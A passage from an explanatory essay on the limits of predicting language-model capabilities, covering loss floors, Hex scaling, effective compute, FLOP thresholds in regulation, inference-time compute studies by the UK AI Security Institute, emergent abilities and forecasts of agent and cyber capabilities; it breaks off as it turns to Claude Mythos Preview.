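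These factors are so large because the curve is nearly flat. According to the original formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers its loss by only about 0.07 nats, so a forecast with that small an error in loss can be wrong about compute by a factor of ten. Whether the forecast is precise enough depends on which quantity matters for the decision. Lawmakers who set a FLOP limit to keep loss above some level need the compute figure, which the data determine poorly.

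### The unknown floor

Suppose that writers who begin "She poured the tea into the" continue with "cup" half of the time, "mug" a quarter of the time and "pot" a quarter of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities still has an average surprisal of 1.5 bits, because it cannot predict which word a particular writer will choose. A model that assigns the three words equal probability has an average of about 1.58 bits. Of this total, 1.5 bits are the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor, and the other 0.08 is the model's error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this split as an exact identity that holds for any model, but researchers can measure only the total.

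The floor is therefore an estimate. The entropy of a text can be no higher than the loss a model reaches on it, but measuring that loss doesn't show how much lower the entropy might be. The 2020 formula had no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend would eventually have to level off. They found that two of their power laws would contradict each other at about 10^24 FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction. Developers have since trained models with well over 10^24 FLOP, and loss has continued to fall.

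*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of the lowest achievable loss, 0.317 nats per byte on a sample of recent text (a byte is about one letter of English). The best model in that comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, has a loss of 0.334. If the estimate is right, the loss can fall by only another 0.017. If the true floor is 0.300, it can fall by twice as much, and an improvement of 0.008 would close about a quarter of the remaining gap instead of about half.

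The size of the gap matters because a small fall in loss near the floor can be a large improvement. In the worked example with the original constants, the total loss falls by only 6 per cent, from 1.94 to 1.81, but the part above the floor falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that if someone attached a string of random characters to every text, every model's loss would rise by the same amount. All improvements would then look smaller as percentages, even though the models had learned just as much about language.

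*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason not to read a flattening loss curve as a sign that a model's abilities are levelling off. As models that predict images grew, their loss approached the floor and the curve flattened. When the researchers trained the same models further to recognise what the images showed, accuracy kept improving smoothly with size, even where the loss had almost stopped falling. They concluded that the "last few bits" may contain much of the meaning. This evidence is about images, and the researchers could not yet estimate a floor for language.

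Future models may also achieve a lower error than the fitted floor. Henighan and colleagues could interpret the floor as the entropy of the data only by assuming that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would predict the data perfectly. If the method has a defect that increasing the model's size can't fix, the floor includes the error caused by that defect, and a better method can go below it.

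### Hex, where compute does predict skill

In some narrow domains, researchers can predict skill directly from compute, without first predicting loss. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple and changing the board size changes the difficulty.

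The players were programs based on AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to see where they lead, and training makes the network more likely to suggest the moves that the search found best. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training, and saved 2,800 versions during training. These versions played about 700 million games against one another. Jones used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

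On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed flat at first, then rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Along the rising part, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, enough to win roughly 95 per cent of games against the weaker version. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Each increase in the width of the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The pattern was regular enough for Jones to predict results on large boards from results on small ones.

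Jones also varied the run-time compute by letting the trained programs search more or fewer positions before each move. A program trained with ten times the compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the run-time compute. More search could also make up for less training, until further searching stopped helping. So even in Hex, a limit on training compute would not determine a program's strength unless someone also limited its run-time compute.

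Jones found none of the sudden jumps one might expect if a program had discovered a key insight, but warned that this might be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar regularities that other researchers found in Connect Four and Pentago, so Hex is not the only board game that shows them.

This success is hard to repeat with language models. A Hex program is trained only to win, which is also what its rating measures. A language model is trained to predict text, but the people who worry about it care about its ability to do research or break into computers. Hex also has an agreed score with a meaningful zero. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones set its rating to zero, so every other rating shows how far a player is from perfect play. Research ability can't be scored this way because there is no perfect researcher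 to compare a model with.

The rules of Hex also set a true bound on performance, because no program can do better than perfect play against a perfect opponent, however much compute it uses. The line relating Elo to compute has a weaker basis. It is drawn from the best results of about 200 models trained with one algorithm, and a better algorithm might reach the same rating with less compute.

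## What a count of training operations leaves out

Jones could relate compute to playing strength because every Hex program learned by the same algorithm. Developers of language models keep changing their methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The count also leaves out computation after training, and a finished model can do more if its users let it compute for longer. An estimate of a model's limits based on training operations has to correct for both.

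### Effective compute

Researchers account for better methods with a quantity called effective compute, the amount of compute that an older method would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = operations used × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is the number of operations the older method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the newer method needs. Suppose a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2024, and 2 × 10^24 FLOP with a new method a year later. The multiplier is 5. If the developer then uses 10^25 FLOP for a run with the new method, the run's effective compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, counted in operations of the 2024 method.

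Nobody has checked that last figure by training a model with the 2024 method and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to see whether it would match the new model. Researchers can instead estimate such figures in two ways. They can train a series of small models with each method, fit a scaling law to each series, and measure how far apart the two curves are. Or they can collect models released over several years and check how much less compute the later ones needed to reach a given score. The first approach isolates the effect of the method, but only at sizes that researchers can afford. The second uses the models people care about, but outsiders often have to estimate their training compute, and the multiplier includes everything that changed between models, from the architecture to the choice of training text.

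### How fast methods improve

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated the rate again using their capability index, which makes no assumption about compute and so can be compared with it. They found a rate of about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty, and described their results as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. That is fair given how uncertain both rates are, but the difference compounds. Over three years, threefold annual progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 27, and sixfold progress reduces it by a factor of 216.

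An analysis on LessWrong gives a much higher figure, though its author warned that it was quick and might contain major mistakes. It estimates "catch-up", meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls after a model first reaches it. The author took models from March 2023 to September 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each level of the index, the author fitted a line through only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average over all the levels. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

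A critic objected to the inclusion of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient compared with them. When the author repeated the calculation without these two models, the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded that the two models were not responsible for the result.

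The critic's other complaint is harder to answer. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year, so the outcome depends heavily on which few models define each line. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests. Many of the later models reason at length before they answer, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute is computation that has moved to run time. Still, the two sides ended up close together. The critic forecast that an ability that took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025 would take about 3 × 10^23 a year later, a 13-fold fall.

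Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. A developer who is behind can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. That developer also knows that the goal is reachable, and sometimes roughly how the leader reached it.

These rates can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up came at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into RL. A multiplier estimated from earlier data would have predicted the later progress poorly. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of the field, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress to better methods, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. This is one writer's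 judgement, but if it is even roughly right, a count of operations leaves out most of what makes each year's models better than the previous year's.

### Gains that depend on scale

Using a single multiplier per year means assuming that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, but many methods don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives invented numbers for the mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP, so someone who tested it only at the smaller size would dismiss it.

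In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in the historical record. Earlier work had attributed a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to better methods. The researchers removed the main innovations of that period from small models and measured how much each removal reduced efficiency. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from the move from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. They concluded that methods for small models had improved much more slowly than people had assumed.

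An estimate of effective compute should state a scale as well as a date. Davidson guesses that AI companies re-measure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion from ignoring scale small in their own figures. A regulator who takes a rate from the largest runs and applies it to runs a thousand times smaller risks a larger distortion.

### A limit that has to fall every year

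Suppose a government decides that nobody should train a model more capable than today's methods can produce with 10^26 FLOP. If methods improve sixfold in a year, a developer needs only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP (10^26 / 6) to reach the same capability a year later. The government would then have to lower its compute limit to that number, and divide it by six again the following year if methods keep improving at that rate.

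| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Limit today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Twentyfold | 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

After two years at the twentyfold rate, the limit is 2.5 × 10^23 operations, less than half of what Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla in 2022. A thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations per second would need less than three days to reach that limit, compared with more than three years for 10^26 operations. A government that can find every large computing centre may be unable to find everyone who can use a thousand chips for three days.

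If the government leaves the limit at 10^26 operations, the permitted models improve instead. After two years, the largest legal run would be equivalent to a run of 3.6 × 10^27 operations today if the sixfold rate holds, or 4 × 10^28 if the twentyfold rate does.

Which row applies depends on whether a model with the ability in question already exists. If one does, others can learn from it, and the catch-up rate applies. If the limit lies below anything dangerous and every developer respects it, nobody has a stronger model to imitate, and the compute needed for the dangerous ability should fall more slowly. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also give some reason to doubt the smallest numbers in the table, because part of the gain from better methods may disappear in small runs. But a government would have to choose a row before knowing which was right, and after two years the threefold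 and twentyfold rows differ by a factor of 44.

A limit on loss would avoid this arithmetic, since better methods lower the loss directly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit but points out that developers would keep discovering methods they were not allowed to use fully. These methods could leak or be stolen, and a company could catch up very quickly if it broke the limit or the limit was lifted. Under a fixed limit on operations, developers would use the same discoveries immediately.

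### Claude models under 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. California's and New York's AI laws use that figure to decide which models count as frontier models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, also cites Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that many of the models took far less and that outsiders often overestimate the company's training compute.

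Vladimir Nesov, one of those outsiders, recalls in backslashN's thread having guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now considers a figure about four times lower. If the lower figure is right, anyone who used the first guess to relate the models' compute to their abilities would have started with a roughly fourfold error.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Kaplan says better methods have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, so total training compute now reflects a model's abilities much less well than its loss does.

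Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" of its models and gives no figure for any particular one. Nesov notes that the largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could therefore have used more, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. On these guesses, the most capable models remain above the line for now, but another year of sixfold progress would bring a model like Fable 5 well below it.

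It also matters which operations go into the count. backslashN reports that, according to a clarification by McCandlish, Anthropic's figure includes RL as well as pretraining, so the low numbers do not come from leaving out RL. They do leave out all the compute a developer uses outside the run, such as for experiments to find a good method and for generating artificial training text. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Distillation also relies on compute that the count leaves out. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^25. The count for the smaller model is 5 × 10^25, although the company could not have made it this way without the larger run.

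A count of training operations doesn't distinguish between operations of different precision. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, usually 16 or 8 bits, and an operation counts as one FLOP whatever the length. Older chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. For Rubin, a newer Nvidia chip, Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on Rubin chips can therefore report 4.4 times as many operations for the same hardware and the same number of days. The extra operations will make the model better, but each 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one.

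### More ability from the same model

After training, a developer can still make a model more capable without changing its parameters. The simplest way is to let it write more before it answers. A language model performs a roughly fixed number of operations for each token, about two for every parameter it uses. If it must answer at once, it therefore can't solve a problem that takes more steps than fit into one token's computation. If it first writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result when it produces later tokens and build on it.

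Another way to get more from a trained model is to let it try again, though harder problems need more attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of solving one problem in a single attempt, 1 in 100 for a second problem and 1 in 1,000 for a third. To have about an 87 per cent chance of solving each at least once, it needs about 20, 200 and 2,000 attempts respectively. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. If a program must pass a set of checks, a computer can run them on every attempt. Success is harder to check for a business plan, so 2,000 attempts may be no more useful than one.

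A count of training operations leaves out what a model can do with tools after training. A model that can run the code it writes can use the error message to correct its mistake, then run the code again. This takes little computation compared with training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so working through 50 million tokens takes about 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of a training run of 10^26.

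### How test budgets change the result

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much difference this makes. Most tests of AI agents stop the agent after it has used a fixed number of tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI instead raised this limit step by step and recorded how the results changed on tests of hacking, programming, mathematics, academic knowledge and health care.

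On the institute's own hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only once they had 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took 50 million. The newest models were still improving beyond 100 million. On two public programming tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was about 22 per cent with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

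More tokens did not help on every test. On HealthBench, a test about health care, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI's explanation is that an agent can run a program or try an attack and see whether it works, but has no comparable way to check medical advice. Most of the evidence for large gains therefore comes from work that a computer can check.

The researchers also compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time the task takes a skilled person, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of their own hacking tasks. Longer tasks needed more tokens, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for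 a week, so the relationship should be treated as rough. A test with a fixed token limit will therefore cut off the longest tasks first, and those tasks matter most for judging whether a model could replace a researcher.

One of the institute's exercises, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that every model failed.

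Time horizons move in the same way. At the stricter 80 per cent standard, which AISI uses, one recent model had a horizon on hacking tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier it went from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget. Two testers with the same models and the same tasks could thus disagree about how fast AI is progressing simply because one of them paid for more tokens. (The average also hides reversals. Depending on the set of tasks, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of them.)

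### What the extra ability costs

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord argues that using more compute at run time usually adds little ability for the compute used. He examines the charts with which OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy rises in a straight line on these charts, but each step along the horizontal axis multiplies run-time compute by a constant factor, so equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. If small increases in run-time compute always made a model much more capable, a limit on training compute would be nearly worthless.

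The three problems above behave this way, with each solution taking ten times as many attempts as the last. Ord cites an experiment called *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best answer. Between about 20 and 80 per cent, the results also rose in a nearly straight line. So the line on OpenAI's chart isn't enough to show that o1 does anything cleverer than repeated guessing, although Ord suspects it does.

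Ord illustrates the expense with o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The most expensive version of o3 used more than a thousand times as much run-time compute as the cheap version of o1. Running it cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. Ord assumed that each year better methods cut the compute needed threefold and computing becomes 1.4 times cheaper, which together lower the cost about fourfold. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in five years. Replacing the threefold figure with the sixfold estimate of Ho and colleagues shortens this to a little over three years, and using the twentyfold one shortens it to about two. Ord cautions that improvements in training may not carry over to run time at the same rate.

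The cost looks exponential partly because gains are measured in percentage points. Measured in human working time, returns still diminish, but far less sharply. In AISI's figures for the frontier, 20 times the budget gives about 7 times the time horizon. If the relationship is a power law, doubling the tokens lengthens the horizon by a bit more than half. A buyer who needs a 14-hour hacking task done would compare the bill with two days of an expert's wages. Cost rules out routine use of very large budgets for many jobs, but it is a weaker obstacle for a government or a criminal group that needs to succeed only once.

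### Ceilings measured on a finished model

Even thorough testing after training may not show the limits of what a model can do. If the score is still rising when the tester stops, it is only a lower bound, as AISI points out. AISI is trying to work out how large a token budget must be before scores stop rising, and whether results from small budgets can predict results from large ones. Until that succeeds, testers have to use the large budgets. At a billion tokens per task, a single attempt at each of a hundred week-long tasks would use a hundred billion tokens. A budget that was ample for the last model may also be too small for the next, because newer models make better use of long runs.

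A curve that has flattened is better evidence, but only about one way of using the model. An agent whose performance levels off because it can't tell good attempts from bad may improve again if it gets a program that checks its work.

A tester can defend a narrower claim, for example that a given model, with given tools and at most 50 million tokens per task, completed fewer than one in ten attacks of a certain kind. That claim is useful to a company that runs the model on its own computers and can enforce the budget, but it offers no protection once other people have a copy of the parameters and choose the budget themselves. By Ord's figure for the price of computing, the same amount of money would buy them about 5.4 times as many tokens after five years. If AISI's results for hacking tasks carry over, the unchanged model's horizon would then be about three times as long.

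## Predicting particular abilities

Before a larger training run, a developer would want to know which tasks the new model will be able to do. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether anyone can predict this.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

The argument over whether particular abilities can be predicted began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In it, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tests, including some in arithmetic, on which models scored no better than chance across a wide range of training compute, then much better beyond some point. The smaller models' scores did not indicate where that point would be.

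A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the way researchers had scored the tests. For example, the sum 4,827 + 3,516 is 8,343. A model that answers 8,353 has one digit wrong and a model that answers 12 is far off, but a test that accepts only exact answers gives both zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many symbols of an answer would have to change to make it correct, performance on sums like this improved gradually. Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty within a short time.

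Tasks with many steps behave the same way. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 20-step task is then its chance per step raised to the power of 20.

| Success per step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | below 0.001% |
| 85% | 4% | below 0.001% |
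| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |

From the top row to the bottom, success per step rises by less than a quarter, while success on the 20-step task rises from about 1 per cent to 67 per cent. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model that succeeds at 1 per cent of such tasks will score zero on a test of 50 more often than not, and will then look the same as a model that cannot do them at all.

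### What the scoring explanation leaves open

A jump in a score is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A forecaster might have predicted the jump by measuring success per step in smaller models. But outside a test, often only the completed task is useful, and giving partial credit smooths the curve without making the ability to complete the task appear any less abruptly. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a customer who needs a working program cannot use one that is 95 per cent finished.

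To predict how often a model will complete a whole task, a forecaster has to calculate it from the predicted success rate per step, and small errors in that prediction grow with the number of steps. Suppose the forecast is that the next model will succeed at 98 per cent of steps, give or take one percentage point. Its success rate would then be between 54 and 82 per cent on the 20-step task, and between 5 and 37 per cent on the 100-step task. The range for the longer task is wide enough that it could determine whether the model is useful in practice. The forecaster also has to know whether the model can detect and correct its mistakes, since a model that can will complete long tasks more often than the table implies.

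Barak argues that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until a person or model has done it. Barak concludes that even a precise forecast of loss might not reveal which tasks a model could solve that one with a tenth of the compute could not. Prediction also requires choosing the right smooth measure before the large model's results are in, which is much harder than finding one afterward.

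Recent progress on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, is a solid improvement when measured in steps completed and a new ability when measured in completed attacks. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, completed 22 on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts.

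A simple calculation from the step counts overestimates how many attacks the models completed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22 per cent of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46 per cent. The actual figures were 0 and 30 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, because there were so few attempts, or to a few steps being much harder than the rest, and the averages alone are not enough to tell which.

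### How often a trend exists

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a better measure can make some abilities predictable. Later researchers asked how many abilities this covers.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined data from an earlier study on the loss of many models and their scores on 46 tests. Some researchers had reported that scores have a straight-line relationship with a simple transformation of the loss. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to such a line for 18 of the 46 tests, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, as models improved at predicting text, their scores either declined, rose and then fell, scattered too widely to be useful, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

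A trend can also depend on details of the experiment. Two research groups used ten of the same tests, and their results followed different patterns on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose steadily in one group's data but went up and down in the other's. The groups had set up the test differently, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's data showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it.

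These results do not show that 61 per cent of abilities are unpredictable in principle. A score that stays flat and then shoots up may follow a regular S-shaped curve, but a forecaster who has seen only the flat part cannot tell when it will rise. Lourie and colleagues write that they describe current practice, and that better techniques may overcome the problem.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion five months later. Working at Apple, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They skipped loss altogether and predicted accuracy directly from training compute, using a formula with two constants for each test:

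−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants. On multiple-choice tests, the scores were first adjusted so that guessing counted as zero. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent and a second model with ten times the compute scores 50. The left-hand side, which is the negative natural logarithm of the score, falls by about a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The next tenfold increase in compute should reduce it by the same proportion, to 0.52, which corresponds to a score of 59 per cent.

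Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at most, on a test of school mathematics. They argue that predicting the loss first and then converting it to a score is less accurate, because the errors from the two steps add up.

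Both results can be true because the two groups studied different situations. Lourie and colleagues took 46 tests as they found them and counted how many gave a clean line. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 well-known tests, kept the method the same, and for their main forecasts gave every model the same ratio of text to parameters. They also excluded from the fit any score less than 5 percentage points above chance, because such scores are erratic. A developer who controls the whole experiment can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared.

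Someone looking for a bound is asking about abilities that no present model has, so every score so far is at or near the level that Krajewski and colleagues had to discard. Their largest runs also used only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 2,500 times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP, so extrapolating by a factor of 6.7 covers little of that gap.

### A ceiling fitted to thousands of models

Another approach is to ignore individual recipes and look at the best results anyone has achieved with a given amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues, who warned that a new recipe could overturn their fitted limits, based those limits on about 5,000 existing model versions and 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each of six tests, they drew a curve showing the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. All the models had further training after pretraining,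 so the curves describe what developers achieved with pretrained models in practice.

At 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. To check whether such figures hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2 per cent. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

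This method's estimate looks more like a ceiling than any other here, but it is designed to leave about 2 per cent of models above it, or 100 out of 5,000. Those are the models that concern anyone worried about a dangerous ability. The check also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used. It is therefore evidence about what other developers will soon achieve with the same compute, but it doesn't show what would happen with ten times as much.

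On tests of knowledge, pretrained models were close to the ceiling based on pretraining compute before any further training. On mathematics and instruction-following they were well below it, so later training supplied much of the ability. The ceiling was also least stable for mathematics, which suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

### Forecasts during a training run

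A forecaster can do better by waiting until a training run has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues, including Lourie, trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's test scores would develop. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For each new run, the network received the scores from the first 20 per cent of training and the probabilities that the language model gave to 256,000 individual words of text, and predicted the scores for the rest of the run.

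Across 66 tests, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which uses an S-shaped curve to convert average loss into a score, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it an advantage by supplying the true loss at each later point in the run. So even perfect knowledge of a model's loss left a sizeable error in predicting its scores, and the error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

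Part of the improvement came from keeping the individual probabilities, which an average loss discards. When the researchers gave their network only the averages, its predictions got worse.

The network also gives a range that should contain the true score 80 per cent of the time, and in practice the range contained it 77.6 per cent of the time. A developer could use such forecasts as a warning while a large model is training. They can't help in deciding whether to start, because they come only after 20 per cent of the run, which is already 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a run of 10^27. Nobody has shown, either, that a network trained on such small models would work at that size.

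### Forecasts for AI agents

All these tests consist mostly of short questions with short answers, but the abilities that worry people involve agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) contains forecasts for such agents, and the forecast for one of its tests can be compared with the outcome.

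The researchers first tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. The methods came in three pairs, with one method in each pair starting from training compute and the other from a model's release date. In two of the pairs, the release date predicted the best models' scores more accurately. When the forecasts used Elo ratings from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, the typical error was about 10 percentage points starting from the date and 20 starting from compute. These errors are rough because there were few leading models. Still, the date did at least as well as compute, probably because it also reflects better methods for building models. The researchers used only the date for their real forecasts, since most leading developers had stopped publishing their training compute.

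They forecast that by January 2026, agents with a simple set of tools would solve 54 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and agents with the best available set-up would solve 87 per cent. The 33-point difference comes from the set-up, not from training. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering for AI, they expected agents to match experts around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval may reflect the real uncertainty, but it is too wide to be much use to a developer for planning.

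The clearest outcome is for Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security exercises. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to score 66 per cent in January 2026 and to reach 90 per cent in December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from April 2026 to April 2029 for the later date. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to its partners on April 7, scored close to the maximum. This was at the start of that interval, about eight months before the central estimate.

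One test is not enough to judge a method. The researchers had warned that their forecast might be too cautious, because they fitted it mainly to models from before developers turned to long reasoning. But they also thought the forecast was more likely to be far off if progress came late than if it came early, and on Cybench it came early.

### GPT-4's coding score and a reversed trend

The best example of predicting an ability in advance is still OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-4. OpenAI forecast the model's loss and also predicted how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

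OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for their success rates to be practical to measure. If a small model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, researchers need several hundred thousand attempts to measure its success rate, and if it never solves the problem, they have nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the series could solve at least once, given many attempts.

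The same report describes a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether taking a bet was a good decision, regardless of how the bet turned out. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so anyone extending the pattern would have expected GPT-4 to do especially badly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Nothing in the earlier results indicated this reversal, whereas the HumanEval trend held across a thousandfold increase in compute. OpenAI wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict and that it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before future large training runs.

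### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

By 2026, forecasters were closely watching one dangerous ability, finding and exploiting flaws in software. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it described a leap in this ability and limited access to organisations that would use the model for defence. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating.

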